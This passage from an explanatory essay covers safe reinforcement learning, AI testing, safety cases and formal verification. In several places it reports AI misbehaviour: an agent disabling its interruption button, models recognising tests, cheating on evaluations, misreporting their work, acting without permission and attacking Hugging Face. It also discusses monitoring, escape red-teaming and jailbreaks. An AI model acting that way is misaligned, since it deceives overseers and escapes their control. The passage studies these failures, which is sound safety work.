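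A 2026 test suggests that keeping to the limit remains difficult. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compares three constrained methods, FOCOPS, CUP and P3O, on a simulated driving task called FormulaOne, again with a limit of 25. All three kept to the limit at the easiest level. At the next level every run exceeded it, with average costs from 45.1 for FOCOPS to 133.0 for P3O. At the hardest level FOCOPS averaged 27.6, CUP 33.0 and P3O 58.7, and one run of each method stayed within the limit. No method completed a stage of the route, so the comparison can't show which is safest, since a car that makes little progress may meet few hazards. The test also used only three runs per method at each level. Each run lasted a million steps, a tenth of the shortest training in Safety Gym, and longer training might have helped.

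Other recent results are similar, but most come from papers that propose a competing method. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit and that standard CPO was close to it or above it. The finding on Lagrangian methods contradicts the Safety Gym result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, find that even PID versions oscillate and often break the limit, and claim up to 74 per cent fewer violations for their own controller. That figure is the best case, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Since the results depend so much on the multiplier's settings, tuning could explain much of the disagreement.

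Few of these figures show how the agent behaved during training. *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, measures this by averaging the excess cost over all of training and dividing by the limit. A score of 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the limit. Two methods can finish training with the same reward and cost but have very different scores.

### Rules, masks and emergency stops

Engineers often prefer a plain prohibition to a budget. A drone's designer can write the rule "never fly below 10 metres over a road" and have ordinary code enforce it. Reinforcement learning usually does this with an *action mask*, a list of actions the agent may not take in its current state. If the policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask forbids the first, the system rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that several common algorithms,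 including PPO, have versions that accept a mask as an extra input.

Like any check on single actions, a mask also works during training, but it covers only hazards that somebody wrote down and that the sensors can detect.

A rule that restricts only the next move has a less obvious weakness. On the short route, "no move with a collision risk above 5 per cent" permits both risky moves, though together they bring the risk to 9.75 per cent. A stricter rule, "no move that could cause a collision", keeps the drone off the short route in the original example. But suppose a wall shelters move 2 from the wind, and only the moves out of the cell beside the building are risky. The strict rule permits move 2 into that cell, because the move is safe, and then forbids every move out. The drone must then either hover until its battery runs down or break the rule.

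Emergency stops fail in the same way when they come too late. A drone that flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 2.5 metres per second every second needs 20 metres to stop. At 25 metres from the wall it could still stop, but a rule that checks only one second ahead lets it fly on because the next 10 metres are clear. At 15 metres, braking can no longer prevent the collision, yet the rule still permits another second at full speed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes such states as dangerous even though no harm has happened yet. A mask computed from a model of the environment can keep the agent out of them.

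The stop itself also has to be safe. Cutting the power makes sense for a robot arm, but a drone would fall and could hit someone, so it needs a fallback such as braking or landing. The agent may also learn to bypass the stop, as A2C did in *AI Safety Gridworlds* by pressing the button that disabled interruptions.

### Rules in words, trained into a language model

A large language model can produce far too many sentences for anyone to list the forbidden ones. Its developers can instead write the rules in ordinary language and train the model to follow them.

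Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI* in 2022. They wrote a list of principles, the constitution, and had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers against a principle and rewrite them. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, they had a model compare pairs of answers and pick the one that better fitted a principle. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning, much as in RLHF, except that the judgements about harm came from a model instead of people.

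OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* (2024) teaches the model the text of the rules so that it can recall the relevant ones and reason about them before it answers. The developers first generate examples with the rules in the prompt, then remove the rules and train the model on the examples, so it has to recall the rules itself. In a further round of reinforcement learning, another model that is given the rules grades the answers.

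Both methods can use rules that nobody could turn into a cost function, such as "do not help someone stalk a former partner". However, the training signal depends on a model's interpretation of the rule, so an answer can score well without following it. Neither method blocks a forbidden answer when the model produces one. Training on a rule makes breaches less likely, much as a penalty does, but it lacks even the numerical limit of a constrained MDP.

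The evidence on how well such rules hold is weaker than their wide use might suggest. Dantas and colleagues place the Constitutional AI study among those at high risk of bias, which they identify by thin evaluation, claims without figures, or scoring by another language model with no independent check. This rating leaves open whether the method works. They put more trust in Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 popular language-model agents scored above 60 per cent. The benchmark dates from late 2024, so newer models may do better. It also measures safe behaviour in general, so a low score doesn't show whether a model broke a rule from its training or never had one that applied.

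Dantas and colleagues also report that leading models are poor at resisting even basic *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model break its rules, in multi-step tasks. Long tasks are a problem even without an attacker, because small failure rates add up. If an agent followed a rule on 99 per cent of its steps, and its lapses were independent, it would break the rule at least once in about 40 per cent of 50-step tasks. Developers can enforce rules outside the model, with separate software that checks each action. If a rule exists only in the model's training, they have to estimate the failure rate by testing the model in situations where it might break the rule.

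## Testing for unsafe behaviour

Testers run an agent in chosen situations and record what it does. They can do this without understanding how the agent works inside or knowing the probabilities of events in its environment. The conclusions they can justify depend mostly on how they chose the situations.

### Simulations, benchmarks and deliberate searches

A simulated drone can crash without breaking anything, and it can fly much more often than a real one. If a real flight takes ten minutes, 3 million flights would keep one drone busy for about 57 years. A simulator that completes a flight every second needs 35 days. However, the result depends on the simulator's model of the environment being right. If its programmer underestimated the wind, simulating more flights makes the estimate of collision risk more precise but doesn't correct the error.

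A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases. If a drone fails 5 out of 100 benchmark flights, that supports a 5 per cent failure rate in use only if the benchmark flights include the same mix of conditions as real flights. If all five failures happened in strong wind, the drone would fail far more often in a coastal town than in a sheltered valley. Benchmarks are more useful for comparing agents, because every agent faces the same cases.

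In *red-teaming*, testers search for situations that make the agent misbehave. One success proves that the misbehaviour is possible, but it doesn't show how often it will happen, because the testers picked the worst situations they could think of. If they find nothing, the agent may still misbehave in situations that testers with more time or skill might have found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes red teams of AI models that try to get out of the isolated computer systems in which the company trains its models. This seems a fair test of the isolation, since the attackers are about as capable as the models it has to contain, but the company would need to repeat it for every more capable model.

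Engineers can also automate the search for failures. A program simulates a flight, measures how close the drone came to the building, changes the wind slightly and keeps the changes that bring the drone closer. Within a few hundred flights, it may find a gust that would turn up once in a million random flights. The program finds only the kind of failure it measures, so one that measures distance to the building won't detect a dropped package.

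### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that every flight ends in a collision with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then n flights are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this probability is below 5 per cent, the clean record rules out that p with 95 per cent confidence. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms on both sides therefore gives n·p ≈ 3.0, or

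p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It explains why the drone needs 299 clean flights to support a claim of "below 1 per cent" and about 3 million to support "below one in a million". A sample as small as the earlier 20 flights gives a very weak bound.

A test of 473 flights with one collision still supports a claim of "below 1 per cent", provided the tester fixed the number of flights in advance.

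Testers need fewer flights if they know where the danger lies. Suppose that the drone can crash only in a gale and that one flight in 1,000 meets one. By the rule of three, 3,000 flights in gales without a crash support the claim that the risk is less than 0.1 per cent per gale, and therefore less than one in a million per flight. Supporting the same claim with ordinary flights would take three million of them. But the test flights did not establish that the drone can crash only in gales or that one flight in 1,000 meets one, and the bound is wrong if either assumption is false.

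In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software, such as aircraft controls. The usual requirement was a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Seeing one failure would take 1,141,550 years on average with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Because one failure is too few for a reliable verdict, their example of a statistically sound test requires three, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

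Faster tests save time only for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that software receiving one input a month could meet the standard after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight-control software already receives ten or more inputs every second, so running the tests at that speed saves no time.

Road tests run into the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) found that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to provide clear statistical evidence of their safety. The distances are this long because deaths are rare. Human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is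 no worse.

Proving a small improvement takes much more driving. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause N deaths, the count typically varies by about √N through chance alone. A fleet that is 5 per cent safer causes 0.05·N fewer deaths, and we can distinguish that difference from chance only when it exceeds about 1.64·√N. N must then be nearly 1,100, the number of deaths human drivers would cause over roughly 110 billion miles.

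Paddock told Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, that even 10 million miles of driving would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance. A fleet ten times as deadly would cause one death on average, so it would still have a 37 per cent chance of causing none.

Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". Those levels may be enough for some tasks. If one dented package in a hundred is acceptable, a few hundred delivery flights will show whether the system meets that standard, without a formal proof.

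### Why learning agents strain the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions resemble those in use, and that the policy doesn't change. Ordinary software often meets these assumptions only roughly, and learning agents can violate them in more ways.

The 299 flights are not independent if the drone makes them all on one calm afternoon, because they share the same weather. They are also not independent if the agent remembers earlier flights, since a near miss on flight 10 can change what it does on flight 11. Identical copies of a drone share the same flaws, so if glare from a new glass tower confuses one, it will probably confuse the whole fleet on the same sunny morning.

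Butler and Finelli describe how engineers assumed, without checking, that separately written programs fail independently. Separate teams wrote versions of the same program and the versions voted, so that a mistake in one would be outvoted. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing may not reveal this correlation when failures are rare. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures.

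OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including alignment training, isolation and monitoring, so that others can help if one fails. Several layers are better than one, but there are no good grounds for multiplying their failure rates, because the same model faces every layer and an ability that gets it past one may help it past the next. If each of three layers failed once in 1,000 attempts, multiplying the rates would put the chance of all three failing at one in a billion, but that calculation assumes the failures are independent.

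Test conditions are hard to match even with ordinary cars. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read from the RAND report's graph that 1 million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human-driven ones. A hundred cars could drive that far in a year. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A learning agent's behaviour also affects which conditions it meets. A drone that has learned to save energy by flying lower will come across power lines that it never met in the tests.

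OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways after some staff were given access to it, and that the tests before release had not captured this behaviour. OpenAI concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. This result is encouraging, but the replay favoured the safeguards because their designers already knew about those failures.

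The assumption that the policy stays fixed causes the most trouble, because a learning agent becomes a different program after every update. Butler and Finelli considered the comparable case of programmers who test, fix what fails and test again. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. This estimate also assumes that repairs keep improving the program, but a drone that retrains after a collision may avoid that building and fly worse elsewhere. A bound from its earlier flights applies to the retrained policy only if someone can limit what the update changed, which requires statistical methods designed for repeated updates.

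### Agents that recognise tests or cheat on them

A drone behaves the same in a test flight as in a delivery if its sensors record the same things, but a large language model may detect signs that a task is artificial. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over one experimental training run.

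Suppose a model breaks a rule on 5 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.794 × 5, or about 4 per cent, which is slightly too low. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, they will measure 0.25 per cent, a twentieth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind won't reveal the error.

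The rise came from a single run, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. But researchers usually detect recognition by reading the model's written reasoning, so they can miss cases where the model doesn't write it down.

Agents can also cheat on a test, for instance by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. This is often reward hacking carried over from training, and it can make a result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate its *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored the cheating. Counting a cheated run as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. Either choice can be defended,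 because the model didn't do the task as intended but might have been able to. The fact that the model cheated so often may be more informative than either number for judging whether it is safe to use.

### Finding failures that nobody specified

Despite these limits, testing can do things that no other method in this field can. It examines the real system, including bugs in its code and dirt on its camera. It needs no environment model, so a test flight can encounter a new crane that nobody added to the map. People watching the flights can also notice behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. A drone that waits out gusts by hovering outside bedroom windows satisfies "never hit a building", but a tester would see the problem at once.

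Test results can change what a company does. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in internal tests. thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the results. She said the new model was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It would be hard to write a specification in advance that covered every case of either fault.

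The result is also more robust than a failure rate would be, because OpenAI was comparing two models and anything unrealistic about the tests would probably have affected both. Evaluation awareness would normally make a model look better than it is, so it is an unlikely explanation for a bad result, though it would have made a good result much weaker evidence.

Testing a capable agent can itself cause harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes one such case from July 2026, when an OpenAI model targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI has since concluded that the responsible course is to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This makes training and the tests within it safer but less like actual use, since many customers will connect the model to the internet.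 Developers can narrow the gap by first releasing a model to a few closely monitored users, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but some of the testing then happens in the real world.

### Safety cases

A developer who has 299 clean flights, a simulation study and a red-team report still has to explain why this evidence shows that the drone is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument that does this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers start well before the tests, by deciding which parts of the world belong to the system and under what operating conditions they will argue for its safety. They then keep the argument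 up to date until they retire the system.

For the drone, the main claim might be that fewer than one flight in 100 over this town hits a building when winds are below 30 kilometres per hour. For the 299 clean flights to support this, the developer also has to argue that they covered the town's usual winds, that the drone stays on the ground in stronger winds, and that the installed policy is the one that flew the tests. If the drone keeps learning, the claim about the policy becomes false, and a reviewer can see that the clean flights no longer support the main claim. The format adds no evidence, but it makes assumptions harder to leave unstated.

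OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because new abilities bring new complexity and make it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

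Under the guidelines, developers should check training data and scoring to make sure neither rewards cheating, contain and monitor the model, and get approval from senior staff. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking. The guidelines don't cover the use of finished models, but OpenAI said in November that it also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

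Outsiders now check part of this work. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to do so, that strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The evidence for the second and third claims depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no subversion is weak evidence of its absence if the monitors can't detect it.

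Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects developers under commercial pressure to offer arguments that nobody can properly judge and to carry on with "a stamp of approval". The number of tests required supports at least his first point. If society will accept only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a developer would need about 3 million independent trials under realistic conditions, and a disaster in any one of them would be the kind of harm the testing was meant to prevent. The safety case therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the containment works. Such evidence is easier to dispute than a count of disaster-free trials.

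Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports OpenAI's proposal of 30 November that developers across the industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This proof would consist of test results and argument. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, but that a safety case should still be clear and checkable, and ideally put a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

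A safety case can still include mathematical proofs for some of its parts. For example, an engineer could prove that the drone's software never permits a take-off when the wind sensor reads above 30 kilometres per hour. This claim concerns a small piece of code and a single number, so the proof could cover every possible reading once the requirement is in a form a computer can check.

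## Stating behaviour in logic and checking it

Before a computer can check a requirement, someone has to write it in a language with exact rules. The usual choice for behaviour over time is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for checking programs in 1977. A formula starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "collision" or "delivered". It combines them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), and it has four main operators for time:

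- X a: a is true at the next step.
- F a: a is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G a: a is true now and at every later step ("always").
- a U b: b becomes true at some step, and a is true at every step until then.

Two of the drone's requirements are short. "Never collide" is G ¬collision, and "eventually deliver" is F delivered. A third takes more care: after a wind warning, the drone must not enter the corridor beside the building until the all-clear. Let "enter" be true on any move that takes the drone into the corridor. A natural first attempt is

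G (warning → (¬enter U clear)).

This is wrong, because U requires the all-clear to come at some point. If the wind never drops and the drone stays out of the corridor forever, the formula is false although the drone did nothing wrong. The corrected version adds that case:

G (warning → ((¬enter U clear) ∨ G ¬enter)).

Operators can also be nested. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) describes an office robot that has to keep returning to two rooms. G F room1 means that at every step the robot will visit room 1 again in the future, so the visits never stop.

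### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* requires that nothing bad ever happens. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. Goodall and colleagues call the record up to that point a *bad prefix*. For G ¬collision, a bad prefix is the record of a flight up to impact. The corrected corridor rule is also a safety property, since its bad prefixes end with the drone entering the corridor between a warning and the all-clear.

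A *liveness property* means that something good eventually happens, and no finite record can violate it. A drone that has hovered for three weeks hasn't violated F delivered, because it might still deliver tomorrow. Few customers would accept such a delay, so a designer would probably write "deliver within 12 moves" instead. This is a safety property, because a flight that hasn't delivered by move 12 has violated it. The faulty corridor rule contained a hidden liveness requirement that the all-clear eventually come, which the drone could not control.

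### Model checking

A model checker first turns the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the events of a flight one step at a time and remembers only what matters for the rule. The automaton for the corridor rule has three states. It starts in "calm", moves to "warned" at a wind warning and returns to "calm" at the all-clear. If the drone enters the corridor while the automaton is in "warned", it moves to "violated" and stays there. (This assumes that no two of these events happen on the same move.)

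Next, the checker combines the automaton with the environment model. Each state of the combined model, called the *product*, pairs the drone's position with the automaton's state. "At the corridor entrance, calm" and "at the corridor entrance, warned" are therefore different states, although the drone is in the same place. A policy that depends only on the drone's position would have to act the same way in both, so it couldn't use the corridor in calm weather and avoid it after a warning. Goodall and colleagues point out that policies for LTL goals generally need some memory, which the automaton supplies.

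The checker then follows every action and every possible outcome from the starting state until it finds no new states. If it reaches "violated", it returns the path as a counterexample, such as "take off, receive warning, enter corridor". If it never does, the rule holds for every behaviour the model allows. For a liveness property, it looks for a loop that the drone could stay in forever, such as hovering in one cell without delivering.

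When the model has probabilities, the checker can calculate the chance of a violation by working backwards. Before move 3 of the short route, the drone's collision risk is 0.05. Before move 2, it is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975,

the figure from the original example. Where the drone has a choice, the checker takes the lower value to find the risk of the safest policy, or the higher value to find the worst. At the start, the safest policy takes the long route and has a risk of 0. The worst flies in and out of the corridor until it crashes, so its risk is 1 if flights have no time limit. An agent that moves at random during training could be anywhere between the two.

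In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) describe how a checker computes such values for all states and actions at once, by linear programming or by repeated updating. They add that the results' validity depends only on the model's quality.

### State explosion

The search is exhaustive, so the computation it needs grows with the number of states. Each object added to the model multiplies that number, a problem known as *state explosion*. Suppose the model divides the air over a town into 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 cells. One aircraft has 100,000 possible positions, two have 10¹⁰ combinations of positions, and four have 10²⁰. A computer that examined a billion combinations per second would need about 3,200 years to check all the combinations for four aircraft.

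One remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect the requirement. Tracking whether each of the drone's 30 parcels has been delivered multiplies the number of states by 2³⁰, or about a billion, but deliveries usually don't affect collisions. For Pac-Man and warehouse robots, Jansen and colleagues removed the record of which rewards the agent had collected, and the models they checked were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. The engineer has to be right about what is irrelevant. If a heavy load makes the drone slower to turn, the undelivered parcels do affect collisions.

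### Theorem proving

A grid of cells only approximates a real flight, in which position and speed change continuously. In *theorem proving*, a person and a computer program derive the requirement from the laws of motion, and the program checks every step.

Take the drone that flies towards a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed and b its braking strength, the speed it can lose per second. The drone can still stop in time if

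v² ≤ 2·b·d.

The proof uses the quantity 2·b·d − v². While the drone brakes, the distance d falls at rate v and the speed v falls at rate b, so the quantity changes at rate −2·b·v + 2·v·b = 0. If it was not negative when braking began, it therefore never becomes negative. But if the drone reached the wall at any speed above zero, d would be 0 and the quantity would be −v², which is negative. So the drone stops in time.

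This argument covers every speed, distance and braking strength, which no list of states could do. It also gives a rule for control software that decides once a second. The drone may fly on at its current speed only if the inequality will still hold a second later, so it needs room for one second's travel plus its stopping distance. At 10 metres per second with b = 2.5, that is 10 + 20 = 30 metres. The faulty emergency stop in the earlier example let the drone fly on with only 25 metres left.

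Theorem proving takes more human work than model checking, which doesn't need a person to supply a quantity like 2·b·d − v². Someone had to think of that quantity, and finding its equivalent for a drone that also turns in gusty wind is much harder. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

### Planners, brakes and cameras

*The First Law of Robotics* (1994), by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, was an early attempt to give an agent formal conditions against harm. Its title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. The paper deals with planners, which are programs that look for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner that has to free disk space might delete the only copy of someone's thesis, because the goal doesn't mention the thesis.

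Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of condition. Under dont-disturb(C), the planner may not use any action that makes C false. Under restore(C), it may make C false temporarily but must make it true again by the end, so a delivery robot could open a garden gate if it closed the gate afterwards. The planner checks these conditions before the agent acts. However, the method required complete knowledge of the starting situation, actions with predictable results, and someone to list the conditions, and it left open how to define harm in general.

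Perception makes the problem much harder. In automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera takes pictures, a neural network detects objects in them, and a controller applies the brakes. To prove that the car keeps a safe distance, an engineer needs a specification, a model of the car and a model of its surroundings, and all three are difficult to write.

An engineer modelling a car's surroundings does not know how many other road users there will be or what they will do. If the model allows them any behaviour, every car fails the check, as with the erratic aircraft mentioned earlier. The engineer therefore has to estimate probabilities and account for the error in those estimates.

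The specification is hard to write because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. One alternative is to specify the distance that the car as a whole must keep from pedestrians, then work out what the detector has to achieve. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. The detector can therefore safely miss someone 200 metres away, provided it detects her before she is within 25 metres plus the distance the car covers while reacting.

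The car itself is hard to model because its network may have tens of millions of parameters and many possible inputs. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, a number with over four million digits. If the network keeps learning, a model of the car also goes out of date.

Even with all three, the proof may be impossible, since no algorithm can answer every such question about systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Engineers usually handle large systems by proving each part separately and combining the proofs, but that requires a specification for each part, and the detector has no complete specification. They would prefer to design the system to be correct from the start, but methods for doing this with learned components are still immature.

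### Turning a formula into a reward

The automaton can generate the reward that a reinforcement learning agent needs. A *reward machine* is an automaton that gives a reward, possibly negative, on each transition. For the drone, it might add 10 points when the parcel arrives and subtract C points on a move to "violated". The designer then doesn't have to work out by hand which situations to reward. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) suggests translating a warehouse agent's requirement to "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions" into a reward machine. Delgrange warns that reward machines can become extremely large, which makes verification harder.

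The policy that earns the most reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) identifies two ways that earlier translations of formulas into rewards fail.

The first occurs when there are several ways to succeed. For example, a drone starts in one corner of a 2 × 2 grid, with landing pads in the two neighbouring corners and a forbidden cell in the far corner. It can rest or move, and a move takes it to either neighbouring cell with equal probability. It has to settle on one of the pads and never enter the forbidden cell. It can always succeed by moving once and then resting wherever it lands. But the earlier translation built a separate reward for each pad. A drone that gets its reward only from the first pad will leave the second one, and half of those moves end in the forbidden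 cell. It reaches its pad with probability 2/3 and the forbidden cell with probability 1/3.

The second failure arises because rewards depend on how often something happens, whereas a formula such as G F site requires only that the visits never stop. Suppose one policy always visits the site every tenth step, and another has a 50 per cent chance of visiting on every step and a 50 per cent chance of never visiting. At 1 point per visit, they average 0.1 and 0.5 points per step. An agent that maximises reward therefore picks the second policy, which violates the formula half the time.

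Hahn and colleagues fixed the translation by using a different kind of automaton and ending runs at random. Each time the automaton registers progress, here a visit to the site, there is a small probability 1 − ζ that the run ends and the agent receives 1 point, which is the only reward. A policy that keeps visiting forever receives the point with probability 1, however rarely it visits, so the reliable policy scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5.

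A policy that visits ten times and then stops still gets some undeserved credit, 9.6 per cent at ζ = 0.99 and 0.1 per cent at ζ = 0.9999. The paper proves that once ζ is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. How close it must be depends on the environment's probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, but in one such test the learning algorithm still needed a high value to distinguish temporary progress from lasting progress. A high value also makes the reward rare, with one visit in 10,000 rewarded at ζ = 0.9999. The method found the right probabilities on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states.

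Discounting causes a related problem. With γ = 0.99, a collision on move 500 counts for less than 1 per cent as much as one on the first move, so an agent can improve its score by postponing a crash, even though both crashes violate G ¬collision equally. Goodall and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason for using LTL mainly for safety constraints and an ordinary reward for the rest of the task. Other researchers still work on full translations, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes a growing trend towards stating learning goals in LTL and related languages.

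### Why no fixed number of trials is enough

Even with a faithful reward, for some objectives nobody can say in advance how much experience the agent needs. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a PAC guarantee after a finite number of samples is possible only for formulas that can be decided within a fixed number of steps. This includes "deliver within 12 moves" but not "eventually deliver" or "never collide".

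A variant of their argument uses a drone that patrols forever at one of two heights. At one height a thin cable crosses the route, and each lap there ends in a collision with probability p. The other height is safe, but the drone doesn't know which is which. Until it hits the cable, its experience looks the same in both cases and it can only guess. After N training laps, the chance that it hasn't hit the cable is at least (1 − p)^N. To choose wrongly with probability at most δ, it therefore needs

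N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, that is 230 laps. For p = one in a million, it is about 2.3 million. Since p could be smaller still, no number of laps is enough for every possible environment. A wrong choice is also as bad as possible, because a drone that flies past the cable forever will eventually hit it, however small p is. If the drone flies only 100 laps, a one-in-a-million risk per lap adds up to about one in 10,000, which is why a time limit makes the problem learnable.

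Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on small examples and found that the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell. The theorem means that, without prior knowledge, there is no way to confirm when a learner has succeeded, though it may still succeed in a particular environment. If engineers know that every risk in the environment is above some minimum, the guarantee becomes possible. Delgrange recommends certain discounted logics, which are learnable and keep much of LTL's expressive power but give less weight to later events.

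### What the formula leaves out

The central weakness of all these methods is that a proof covers only what someone wrote down. Suppose an engineer proves that the drone meets all three of its requirements. It may still drop the parcel from 30 metres if "delivered" only means that the parcel is on the doorstep. The drone may also stay in the corridor through a storm if the warning comes after it has entered, because the rule only forbids entering. If the wind sensor is broken, "warning" is never true, so every flight satisfies the corridor rule automatically.

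*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) uses hand-written automata to penalise unsafe behaviour. In its Minecraft-like grid, the automata cover lava and hostile creatures, so an agent would get no penalty for falling into a pit that nobody had listed. Someone also still has to choose the size of the penalty. The paper's claim that the method leaves "no room for the unintended consequences of reward misspecification" is therefore too strong.

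Defenders of formal specifications can reply that people can at least inspect and correct them, whereas the assumptions behind a reward are hidden. Anyone who can read the corridor rule can notice the word "enter" and ask about a drone that is already inside, but nobody can tell from a collision penalty of 50 points that it will stop working when a street closes. Jansen and colleagues similarly warn that adjusting rewards can hide bugs.

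I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it assumes that someone competent actually reads the formula.

The faulty first version of the corridor rule looked reasonable too, and specifications for real systems are far longer. Reviewers also tend to find mistakes in a specification more easily than hazards it omits.

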